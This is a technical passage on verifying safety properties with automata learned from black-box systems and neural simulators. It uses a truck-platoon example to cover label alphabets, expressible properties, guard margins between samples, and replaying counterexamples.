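Suppose *high* means failure, and the engineer uses the 33% to predict how often two controllers will fail. The first sends +1 twice after a reset. The table of labels gives a failure probability of 1 − (2/3)², or 56%, but this controller fails every time. The second alternates between −1 and +1. After ten inputs of +1, the table gives a failure probability of 98%, but this controller never fails.

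The probability after a complete history is fixed, provided that every reset restores the same starting conditions and the mapper always chooses its values in the same way. Tappler and colleagues define their models in terms of such histories. Given enough data, their algorithm would find two states behind *low*, one in which +1 always leads to *high* and one in which it never does. The problem returns when a system needs more states than the data can separate. Each learned state then covers a range of real situations, and its probabilities are averages over the ones the tests happened to reach.

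The mapper's random choices have the same effect. If the simulator fails only for accelerations between −3.10 and −3.11 m/s², a mapper that draws *brake* uniformly from a range 6 m/s² wide gives a failure probability of 1 in 600. A controller that always brakes at −3.105 m/s² would trigger the failure every time. Anyone who reports a failure probability should also report how they chose the test inputs.

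One safeguard is to replace each probability with a range that covers every situation the state could represent. For *low* and +1 in the halving system, that range is 0% to 100%, which is correct but useless. Splitting *low* at 0 would reduce the range to a single value on each side. For a black box, though, the tester has to estimate these ranges by sampling and may miss the extremes.

### Using the last few labels as the state

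A simpler way to divide a label is by what came before it. In a finite-memory model, the state consists of the last l labels and the inputs between them. Control engineers call such a model an l-complete approximation. It allows any next label that the system can produce after those labels and inputs.

With a threshold of 4/3 in place of 1, the halving system has three states: A for values below −2/3, B for values from −2/3 to 2/3, and C for values above 2/3. Suppose a run starts at 0 and receives −1, +1 and +1. The values are −1, 0.5 and 1.25, all labelled *low*. Another +1 gives 1.625, which is *high*. The next label that a finite-memory model allows depends on l:

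| l | What the model remembers | Possible states | Next label after +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *low* | A, B or C | *low* or *high* |
| 2 | *low*, +1, *low* | B or C | *low* or *high* |
| 3 | *low*, +1, *low*, +1, *low* | C | *high* |

Three labels are enough to remove the spurious run in which +1 produces *low* forever. Increasing l can only remove runs, and it never removes a real one as long as the model includes every window the system can produce.

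Longer memory also makes probabilities less dependent on the test inputs. With the threshold at 1, remembering just the last input replaces the 33% and 47% with 0% after −1 and 100% after +1. In any contracting system, states reached after the same long window of inputs are nearly identical, so each probability averages over little variation.

The drawback is that the number of possible windows grows exponentially with l. With i inputs and o labels, there can be up to o · (i · o)^(l−1) windows. The platoon study has six inputs and eight labels, which gives up to 18,432 windows for l = 3 and 884,736 for l = 4, although many of them may never occur.

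#### Building the model from recordings

The tester can collect windows from any recording, including one long run without resets, and the method also works for random simulators. But if a window is missing from the recordings, it is missing from the model too, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A tester can estimate how much the model is missing by taking one randomly placed window, and the label that followed it, from each of many independent runs. The share of these samples that occurred only once is roughly the probability that the next sample will be one not seen before. If 50 out of 100,000 occurred once, about one further sample in 2,000 will show something the model doesn't contain. This estimate holds only for the same mix of inputs, so it doesn't cover a controller that drives the simulator into unusual situations.

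For some systems, no fixed number of past steps is always enough to determine the current state. In the three-state system, alternating +1 and −1 can preserve the difference between A and B indefinitely, so a model with a fixed memory always has to allow for both, whereas a three-state automaton represents them as separate states. The same problem arises with a neural simulator that remembers whether a door is open. Once the step at which the door opened falls outside the model's window, the model must allow the robot both to pass through and to hit the door, unless a label records the door's position.

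## Which safety properties the learned automaton can express

A model checker can test the learned automaton only against statements about input symbols and output labels, but safety requirements are usually about physical quantities such as distances and times. An engineer therefore has to check whether the requirement can be expressed using the labels, and then whether the model checker's result for the automaton also holds for the system.

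### When labels can state a property

A property of concrete runs is expressible if any two runs with the same label trace agree on it, meaning that both satisfy it or both violate it. With ℓ(ρ) for the label trace of a run ρ, a property P is expressible if

ℓ(ρ) = ℓ(ρ′) implies that ρ satisfies P exactly when ρ′ does.

The engineer can then replace P with a set of label traces and describe that set to the model checker. If the condition fails, some safe run and some unsafe run have the same labels, so no formula about labels can distinguish them.

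The condition has to cover every run the mapper could label, including runs the system never produces. Suppose it covered only the system's own runs, and that each input symbol has one fixed value, every reset is exact and the random seed never changes. Each sequence of symbols would then produce one concrete run, so no two runs would share a label trace and every property would meet the condition. But the engineer would already need to know all the system's runs to write down the matching set of label traces.

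A simplified version of the truck platoon has three labels: *crash* for distances below 0.43 metres, *near* from 0.43 up to 0.8, and *clear* from 0.8 upward. The 0.43 threshold comes from the platoon study, and the 0.8 threshold is invented. The requirement is that the trucks never come closer than 0.6 metres. A run that stays at 0.5 metres violates it and a run that stays at 0.7 satisfies it, but both are labelled *near* throughout, so an automaton that uses these labels cannot express the requirement.

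### The nearest stronger and weaker versions

Every property P has two expressible neighbours:

- The stronger version contains a run only if all runs with the same label trace satisfy P.
- The weaker version contains a run if at least one run with the same label trace satisfies P.

Every run that satisfies the stronger version also satisfies P, because it shares its label trace with itself, so proving the stronger version proves P. For the same reason, every run that violates the weaker version also violates P. No expressible property lies strictly between either version and P. If E is expressible and implies P, then every run in E shares its label trace only with runs in E, all of which satisfy P, so E also implies the stronger version.

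For the 0.6 metre limit, the stronger version is "every label is *clear*" and the weaker one is "no label is *crash*". Leaving aside what happens between samples, there are three possible outcomes:

| Labels in the run | Stronger version | Weaker version | Never closer than 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *clear* | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Some *near*, no *crash* | Fails | Holds | Undecided |
| Some *crash* | Fails | Fails | Fails |

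The stronger version may be too strict to be useful. If the controller normally keeps the trucks 0.7 metres apart, ordinary driving violates it.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, met the same gap when they verified a hardware multiplier for 16-bit numbers. They labelled each number with its count of binary digits and wanted to check the overflow signal. The product fits into 16 bits if the two counts add up to at most 16, and overflows if they add up to at least 18. If they add up to 17, the product may or may not fit. For example, 128 × 256 = 32,768 fits and 255 × 511 = 130,305 does not, although both pairs have counts of 8 and 9. They wrote one formula for sums of at most 16 and another for sums of at least 18, but none for 17.

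Requirements with several comparisons need more care. Suppose that whenever the distance is below 0.6 metres, it must return to at least 0.7 metres within three steps. To strengthen this requirement, the engineer widens the trigger to "*crash* or *near*" and narrows the response to "*clear*". To weaken it, the engineer narrows the trigger to "*crash*" and widens the response to "*near* or *clear*".

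Replacing each comparison separately always gives a valid stronger version, but not always the closest one. For example, "the distance is below 0.6 or at least 0.6" is true of every run, but replacing each half with the labels that lie entirely inside it gives "*crash* or *clear*", which is false whenever the label is *near*.

### What the alphabet loses

#### Cuts and clusters in the wrong place

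In the simplest case, the automaton cannot express a property because none of the cuts between distance labels matches the property's boundary, here 0.6 metres. The simplest remedy is to add a cut there. If the tester has stored the raw distances, the mapper can relabel all earlier runs without running the simulator again. The learner then needs new runs only where the finer labels reveal new states.

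It is harder to see that a label contains a hazard when the labels come from clusters. Suppose k-means has grouped observations by the distance between the trucks and their closing speed, with one metre counting as much as 1 m/s. One cluster centre is at 0.5 metres and 0 m/s, and the other is at 0.9 metres and 1 m/s. When the trucks touch at 1 m/s, the observation is (0, 1). Its squared distance is 1.25 to the first centre and 0.81 to the second, so the impact gets the same label as a gap of 0.9 metres.

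The borders between k-means clusters are flat, so linear programming can find the smallest distance that each cluster covers. For the stronger version of the requirement, the engineer must treat every cluster that reaches below 0.6 metres as unsafe, which in this example means both clusters. Adding a separate threshold bit alongside the cluster number, as suggested for CASTLE, avoids the problem.

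#### Quantities without a label

The three labels don't record how fast the gap closes, so no label trace can prove the requirement "the gap never closes at more than 0.7 m/s". The trucks can approach each other quickly while every label is *clear*.

Some violations are still visible if the distance changes continuously. If *crash* follows *clear* half a second later, the gap has shrunk by more than 0.37 metres, so the average closing speed was above 0.74 m/s. If the two samples are two seconds apart, the average closing speed need only have been above 0.185 m/s.

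Aichernig and colleagues recorded both trucks' speeds, so a mapper could have labelled the closing speed directly. With a video simulator, the mapper would have to calculate the closing speed from the distances estimated in two frames. If each estimate can be wrong by 2 centimetres and the frames are a quarter of a second apart, the calculated speed can be wrong by 0.16 m/s.

#### After a trap output

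After a collision, the mapper in the platoon study outputs *crash* until the next reset, so the automaton can't express requirements such as "after a collision, both trucks stop within two seconds". The closest stronger requirement it can express is that no collision happens, and the closest weaker one holds for every run.

The mapper gives the trap output *reverse* priority over the distance, so if the leader rolls backwards and hits the follower, the label is *reverse* and never *crash*. A proof that *crash* never occurs therefore covers only the time before the leader first reverses. To prove that the trucks never collide, an engineer would have to show that neither label occurs.

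#### Inputs without a symbol

A proof on the automaton covers only inputs that have a symbol, as with Waga's all-or-nothing pedals. For the platoon, it does not cover a leader that accelerates at 1.0 m/s² or changes its acceleration after a quarter of a second. Finer output labels would not cover these cases, so the engineer has to add input symbols or bound how much a small change of input can alter the distances.

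### Events between samples

In the platoon study, consecutive samples were 0.5 seconds apart, or 2 seconds if the later input was the long one. The distance could fall below the limit and recover between samples.

A bound on how fast the distance can change limits the size of such a dip. Let L be that bound, let T be the time between two samples, and let d₁ and d₂ be the sampled distances. At a time s after the earlier sample, the distance d satisfies

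- d ≥ d₁ − L · s, because it cannot have fallen faster than L since the earlier sample;
- d ≥ d₂ − L · (T − s), because it cannot rise faster than L before the later one.

Adding the two lines and dividing by two gives

d ≥ (d₁ + d₂)/2 − L · T/2.

If both samples are at least c + L · T/2, the distance therefore stays at or above c for the whole interval. The term L · T/2 is the guard margin. With an invented rate bound of 0.4 m/s, the requirement of 0.6 metres leads to these limits:

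| Time between samples | Guard margin | Sampled distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.05 m | 0.65 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.10 m | 0.70 m |
| 2 s | 0.40 m | 1.00 m |

The label *clear* starts at 0.8 metres, which is enough to rule out a collision during the short inputs but not during the long one. If two samples taken two seconds apart are both exactly 0.8 metres, the distance may have fallen to 0.4 metres in between, which is a collision, even though every label in the run is *clear*.

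An engineer can deal with this in the formula or in the mapper. Input symbols are part of the label trace, so with an extra cut at 1 metre, the formula can require at least that distance before and after every long input. The mapper can instead read the distance every 250 milliseconds, the study's time step, and report the label of the smallest value since the last output. The margin then shrinks to 5 centimetres for all inputs. No reading follows the final sample of a run, so the margin there is L times the full remaining time.

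If the gap can close at a rate of at most a but open only at a slower rate of at most b, the margin falls to a · b · T/(a + b), where T is the time between samples. For example, if the gap closes at up to 0.4 m/s and opens at up to 0.1 m/s, sampling every two seconds requires a margin of 0.16 metres instead of 0.40.

#### Timed requirements

Fainekos and Pappas (2009) give a more general form of this argument in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They measure how far a signal is from violating a formula. If the smallest distance in a run is 0.75 metres, the run's robustness for the 0.6 metre requirement is 0.15, and any other run that stays within 0.15 metres of it also satisfies the requirement. For longer formulas, they take the minimum of the parts' values for "and" and the maximum for "or".

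One of Fainekos and Pappas's examples requires that whenever a signal drops below −10, it rises above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy this, but one barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. They use the robustness of the samples to draw conclusions about the continuous signal. This requires that the signal move no further between samples than its robustness. For a simple distance limit, this condition gives the guard margin.

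Timed formulas also need frequent enough samples. A formula might require the distance to return to 0.8 metres within one second of falling below 0.6. If samples are two seconds apart, there may be no sample in that second.

Other methods of this kind have restrictions too. The main results in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) apply to formulas that do not nest one temporal operator inside another. They cover a fixed distance limit but not "always, if too close, then back within a second". *Automated Verification of Dense-Time MTL Specifications via Discrete-Time Approximation* (Furia, Pradella and Rossi) reduces questions about continuous time to questions about discrete steps, but its method is inconclusive for some formulas.

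A neural simulator has no state between its steps. If the mapper labels every frame, it misses nothing that the simulator generates, and a guard margin is necessary only for conclusions about continuous time. If the mapper skips frames, it still needs the margin, and the rate bound has to hold for the simulator's trucks, which might jump 30 centimetres in one frame even though real trucks cannot.

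### When a verdict carries over to the system

Clarke and colleagues proved the standard result that a property holds for a program if it holds on every path of the program's abstract model. They assign each concrete state of the program to an abstract state. The abstract model must include a transition between two abstract states whenever the program has a transition between concrete states assigned to them, so every path of the program has a matching path in the abstract model.

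Their compiler guarantees this condition by building the abstract model from the program's text. They used it to verify a pipelined arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. Related results in *Property preserving abstractions for the verification of concurrent systems* (Loiseaux, Graf and Sifakis, 1995) increased interest in combining abstraction with model checking.

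Suppose that every label trace of the system is also a trace of the learned automaton H, and that every trace of H satisfies the stronger version of P. Then every label trace of the system satisfies the stronger version, so every concrete run that produces one of those traces satisfies P. This covers all runs whose inputs have a symbol in the alphabet.

The argument works only for properties that every run must satisfy. The property "from every situation, the follower can still avoid a collision" requires a safe continuation to exist, and the model may contain one that the system lacks. Clarke and colleagues point out that, for this reason, proving even the absence of deadlock requires a stronger property.

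If the abstract model violates a property, the program may still satisfy it, because the violating path may be one of the extra ones. Grumberg (2002), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, calls this one-way guarantee weak preservation, in contrast to strong preservation, where the model and the program always agree. Strong preservation is rarely practical because, in the experience of Clarke and colleagues, an exact abstraction generally allows very little simplification.

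#### Learned automata are not over-approximations by default

No compiler guarantees that a learned automaton contains all the system's label traces. The learner has seen finitely many runs, and elsewhere the hypothesis is a guess. The same formula therefore has a different weight depending on how the automaton relates to the system. For an expressible property:

| What the engineer knows about the automaton | The property holds on it | The property fails on it |
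|---|---|---|
| It has every label trace of the system | Proved for the system | Possible violation |
| It has exactly the system's label traces | Proved for the system | Real violation |
| It agrees with all tests so far | Not proved | Possible violation |
| It contains only recorded runs | Not proved | Real violation |

Most learned automata belong in the third row. The incomplete automaton from the platoon study is useful for finding collisions but could not have proved that there are none. Testing the concretized model, as Aarts and colleagues recommend, makes it more likely that the automaton belongs in the first row, but finitely many tests of a black box cannot prove that it does.

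The tests support a weaker, statistical claim. If an engineer stops learning and then runs 10,000 new random tests without finding a mismatch, they can be 95% confident that the automaton gives wrong labels in fewer than about 0.03% of runs drawn the same way. They can infer little from this about a controller that steers toward unusual situations.

Even a complete proof applies only to the system under learning. Suppose a neural simulator's training data contains no icy roads, and the simulator generates normal braking on every road. A proof that its trucks keep 0.6 metres apart may be correct, but real trucks may still collide on ice. The learner cannot detect this error because all its answers come from the simulator. Finding such errors requires comparing the simulator with real measurements.

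### Replaying a counterexample

When a property fails on the automaton, the model checker returns a label trace as a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious if no run of the system with these labels violates the requirement. To find out, the tester resets the system, uses the mapper to turn the input symbols into concrete inputs, and checks the original requirement on the raw outputs.

Suppose the model checker looks for a run that is not always *clear* and returns a path ending in *near*. The replay has three possible results:

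- A raw distance is below 0.6 metres. The system violates the requirement, and the tester has a concrete run to show for it.
- The labels match the path, but the smallest distance is 0.72 metres. The automaton predicted this run correctly, but the labels are too coarse for the requirement. A cut at 0.6 would settle this case.
- The labels differ from the path. For a deterministic model, the hypothesis is wrong, and the learner can use the run as a counterexample. A model that allows several outputs may still be right, because the system may have taken another permitted branch.

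Whether a run violates the safety property depends on its raw values, even if its labels don't match the predicted ones. A run that leaves the predicted path and then comes within 0.5 metres is still a violation.

With fixed input values, exact resets and a fixed seed, one replay shows whether the counterexample is real, though it can miss events between samples. If a symbol stands for a range of values, a safe replay proves little, since a different value for the same *brake* might have caused a collision. The tester can repeat the run with other values, using the raw distance between the trucks to favour those that bring them closer together. For a random simulator, the tester should also vary the seed. Any violation found this way is real, but failing to find one doesn't show that the counterexample is spurious.

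Software can automate the whole cycle when the program's text is available. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* builds on the framework of Clarke, Grumberg and Long and extracts the conditions for its labels from the program. If a counterexample is spurious, the method refines the abstraction and checks again. Its evaluation included a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code. A black-box tester has no program text and must choose each new cut from the requirement or from the raw values in the replays.

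Refinement also has to apply to the right quantity. For the limit on closing speed, adding distance cuts would remove some spurious counterexamples but not all, because a distance label doesn't determine speed.

### Labels without physical meaning

The stronger and weaker versions both require knowing which physical situations each label covers. If the label comes from a threshold, the threshold's definition gives this information. If the label is a code learned by a neural network, an engineer can only collect frames with known distances and record the range of distances for each code.

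Suppose code 17 occurs at distances between 0.65 and 0.90 metres in these frames. It appears safe for a limit of 0.6 metres, but another frame at 0.55 metres might have the same code. Examples can show that a code covers both sides of a limit, but not that it covers only one. If the automaton satisfies "only codes that looked safe occur", that is therefore evidence that the requirement holds, but not proof.

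The quantity may also be missing from the network's internal, or latent, state. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) studies neural simulators that predict learned summaries of future observations instead of pixels. Such a simulator doesn't have to generate an image for a classifier to label, so the mapper would have to read the latent state. A robot's latent state should reflect properties such as an object's weight and how quickly it slows down, but the training objective doesn't include them.

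The study trained models that differed in one design choice at a time: which sensors they received, which sensors they had to predict, and how far ahead they had to predict. It then tested whether a linear function could read each physical quantity from the latent state, and whether the model's forecasts depended on that quantity. The choice of prediction targets affected which quantities were readable. An engineer who needs labels for contact force should test whether it is readable before building a mapper on the latent state. If a quantity is readable but has no effect on the forecasts, its labels would describe the present without affecting what the simulator does next.

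#### Physically interpretable world models

Some researchers want to build the physical meaning into the simulator. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) defines the goal with a function v that translates a latent state z into the environment's physical state, such as positions and speeds. The simulator's rule dyn for the next latent state must then fit the real dynamics dyn_phys:

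v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)) for every latent state z.

In words, running the simulator for one step, then reading off the physical state, gives the same result as reading off the physical state, then letting real physics run for one step. With such a function, the mapper could apply thresholds to v(z) and get labels in physical units. A verdict on the simulator would also apply to the real environment from the same starting state, because the two would behave alike.

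Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy the equation exactly, and small errors can add up over many steps. If each step adds an error of up to 1 centimetre in distance and real physics does not amplify differences, the error after 40 steps can reach 40 centimetres. A limit of 0.6 metres on the real trucks would then require a limit of 1 metre in the simulator. If physics amplifies differences, the margin has to be larger.

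*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (2024) describes a training method that ties the latent state to physical variables using information about how their values are distributed, rather than exact measurements for each image. The method also gives the model a known structure for the dynamics. In three case studies, including one on the DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car, one type of architecture combined with quantized latents gave the most robust and interpretable results. These models also predicted further ahead and recovered physical parameters better than purely data-driven ones.

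Quantized latents with a physical meaning would suit an automata learner because each value could serve as a label with known units. The experiments measured prediction and interpretability, but did not test whether a model checker could prove anything with these labels.

### One alphabet per requirement, or one for all

An alphabet built for a single requirement can be very small. For the 0.6 metre limit, with samples half a second apart, three labels are enough: violation below 0.6 metres, safe at 0.7 metres or more, and undecided in between. A general alphabet might instead divide the distance into ten ranges in case someone later asks about other limits.

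The advantage of using few labels is that the automaton can be smaller. Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik state in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* that the size of a model's smallest possible abstraction depends closely on which temporal properties it has to preserve. Their abstraction is smaller because it doesn't preserve properties that refer to the next step. Such properties include a requirement that something happen within three steps, but not a requirement that a limit always hold.

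Using few labels also has a disadvantage, since each new requirement may need a new automaton. Storing the raw outputs reduces this work because the mapper can relabel old runs. The tester can also record the smallest distance observed on each transition. If a later requirement sets a limit of 0.5 metres and a transition has a recorded minimum of 0.47, the tester can immediately produce a violation. A recorded minimum of 0.52 does not prove that the transition always meets the limit, because a different run through it may come closer.

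A tester can also answer questions by combining separate automata. Suppose two automata for the same deterministic system share input symbols, but one has cuts at 0.4 and 0.8 metres and the other at 0.6 and 1.0. If both are correct, the tester can run them side by side on the same inputs and get a pair of labels at each step, which places the distance in one of five ranges. The combined automaton needs no new queries, and its number of states is at most the product of the two automata's state counts.

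Clarke and colleagues combined results in a similar way to check the value computed by their multiplier. They replaced one input and the output with their remainders after division by 5, then repeated the check with 7, 9, 11 and 32. Together, the five remainders distinguish 110,880 values, more than the 65,536 that fit into 16 bits, although no single remainder determines the product. The five checks took just under half an hour on a computer of the time. Checking the same formulas without the abstractions was impractical.

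Running models side by side works less well if they allow several outputs, because separate models do not record which outputs occur together. The pair can then include combinations that the system never produces. For example, suppose one automaton may output *on* or *off* for the brake light and the other may output *near* or *clear*. The pair allows *near* with the light off, even if the system always switches the light on before *near* occurs. A requirement that links the two signals needs both in one label.

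In most projects, the cuts from all the written requirements, with their guard margins, define a reasonable starting alphabet, provided that the tester stores the raw outputs. A finer alphabet is more attractive when access to the simulator is temporary, because if the provider replaces the model, the tester can relabel the stored runs but cannot run the new queries that a later question would need.
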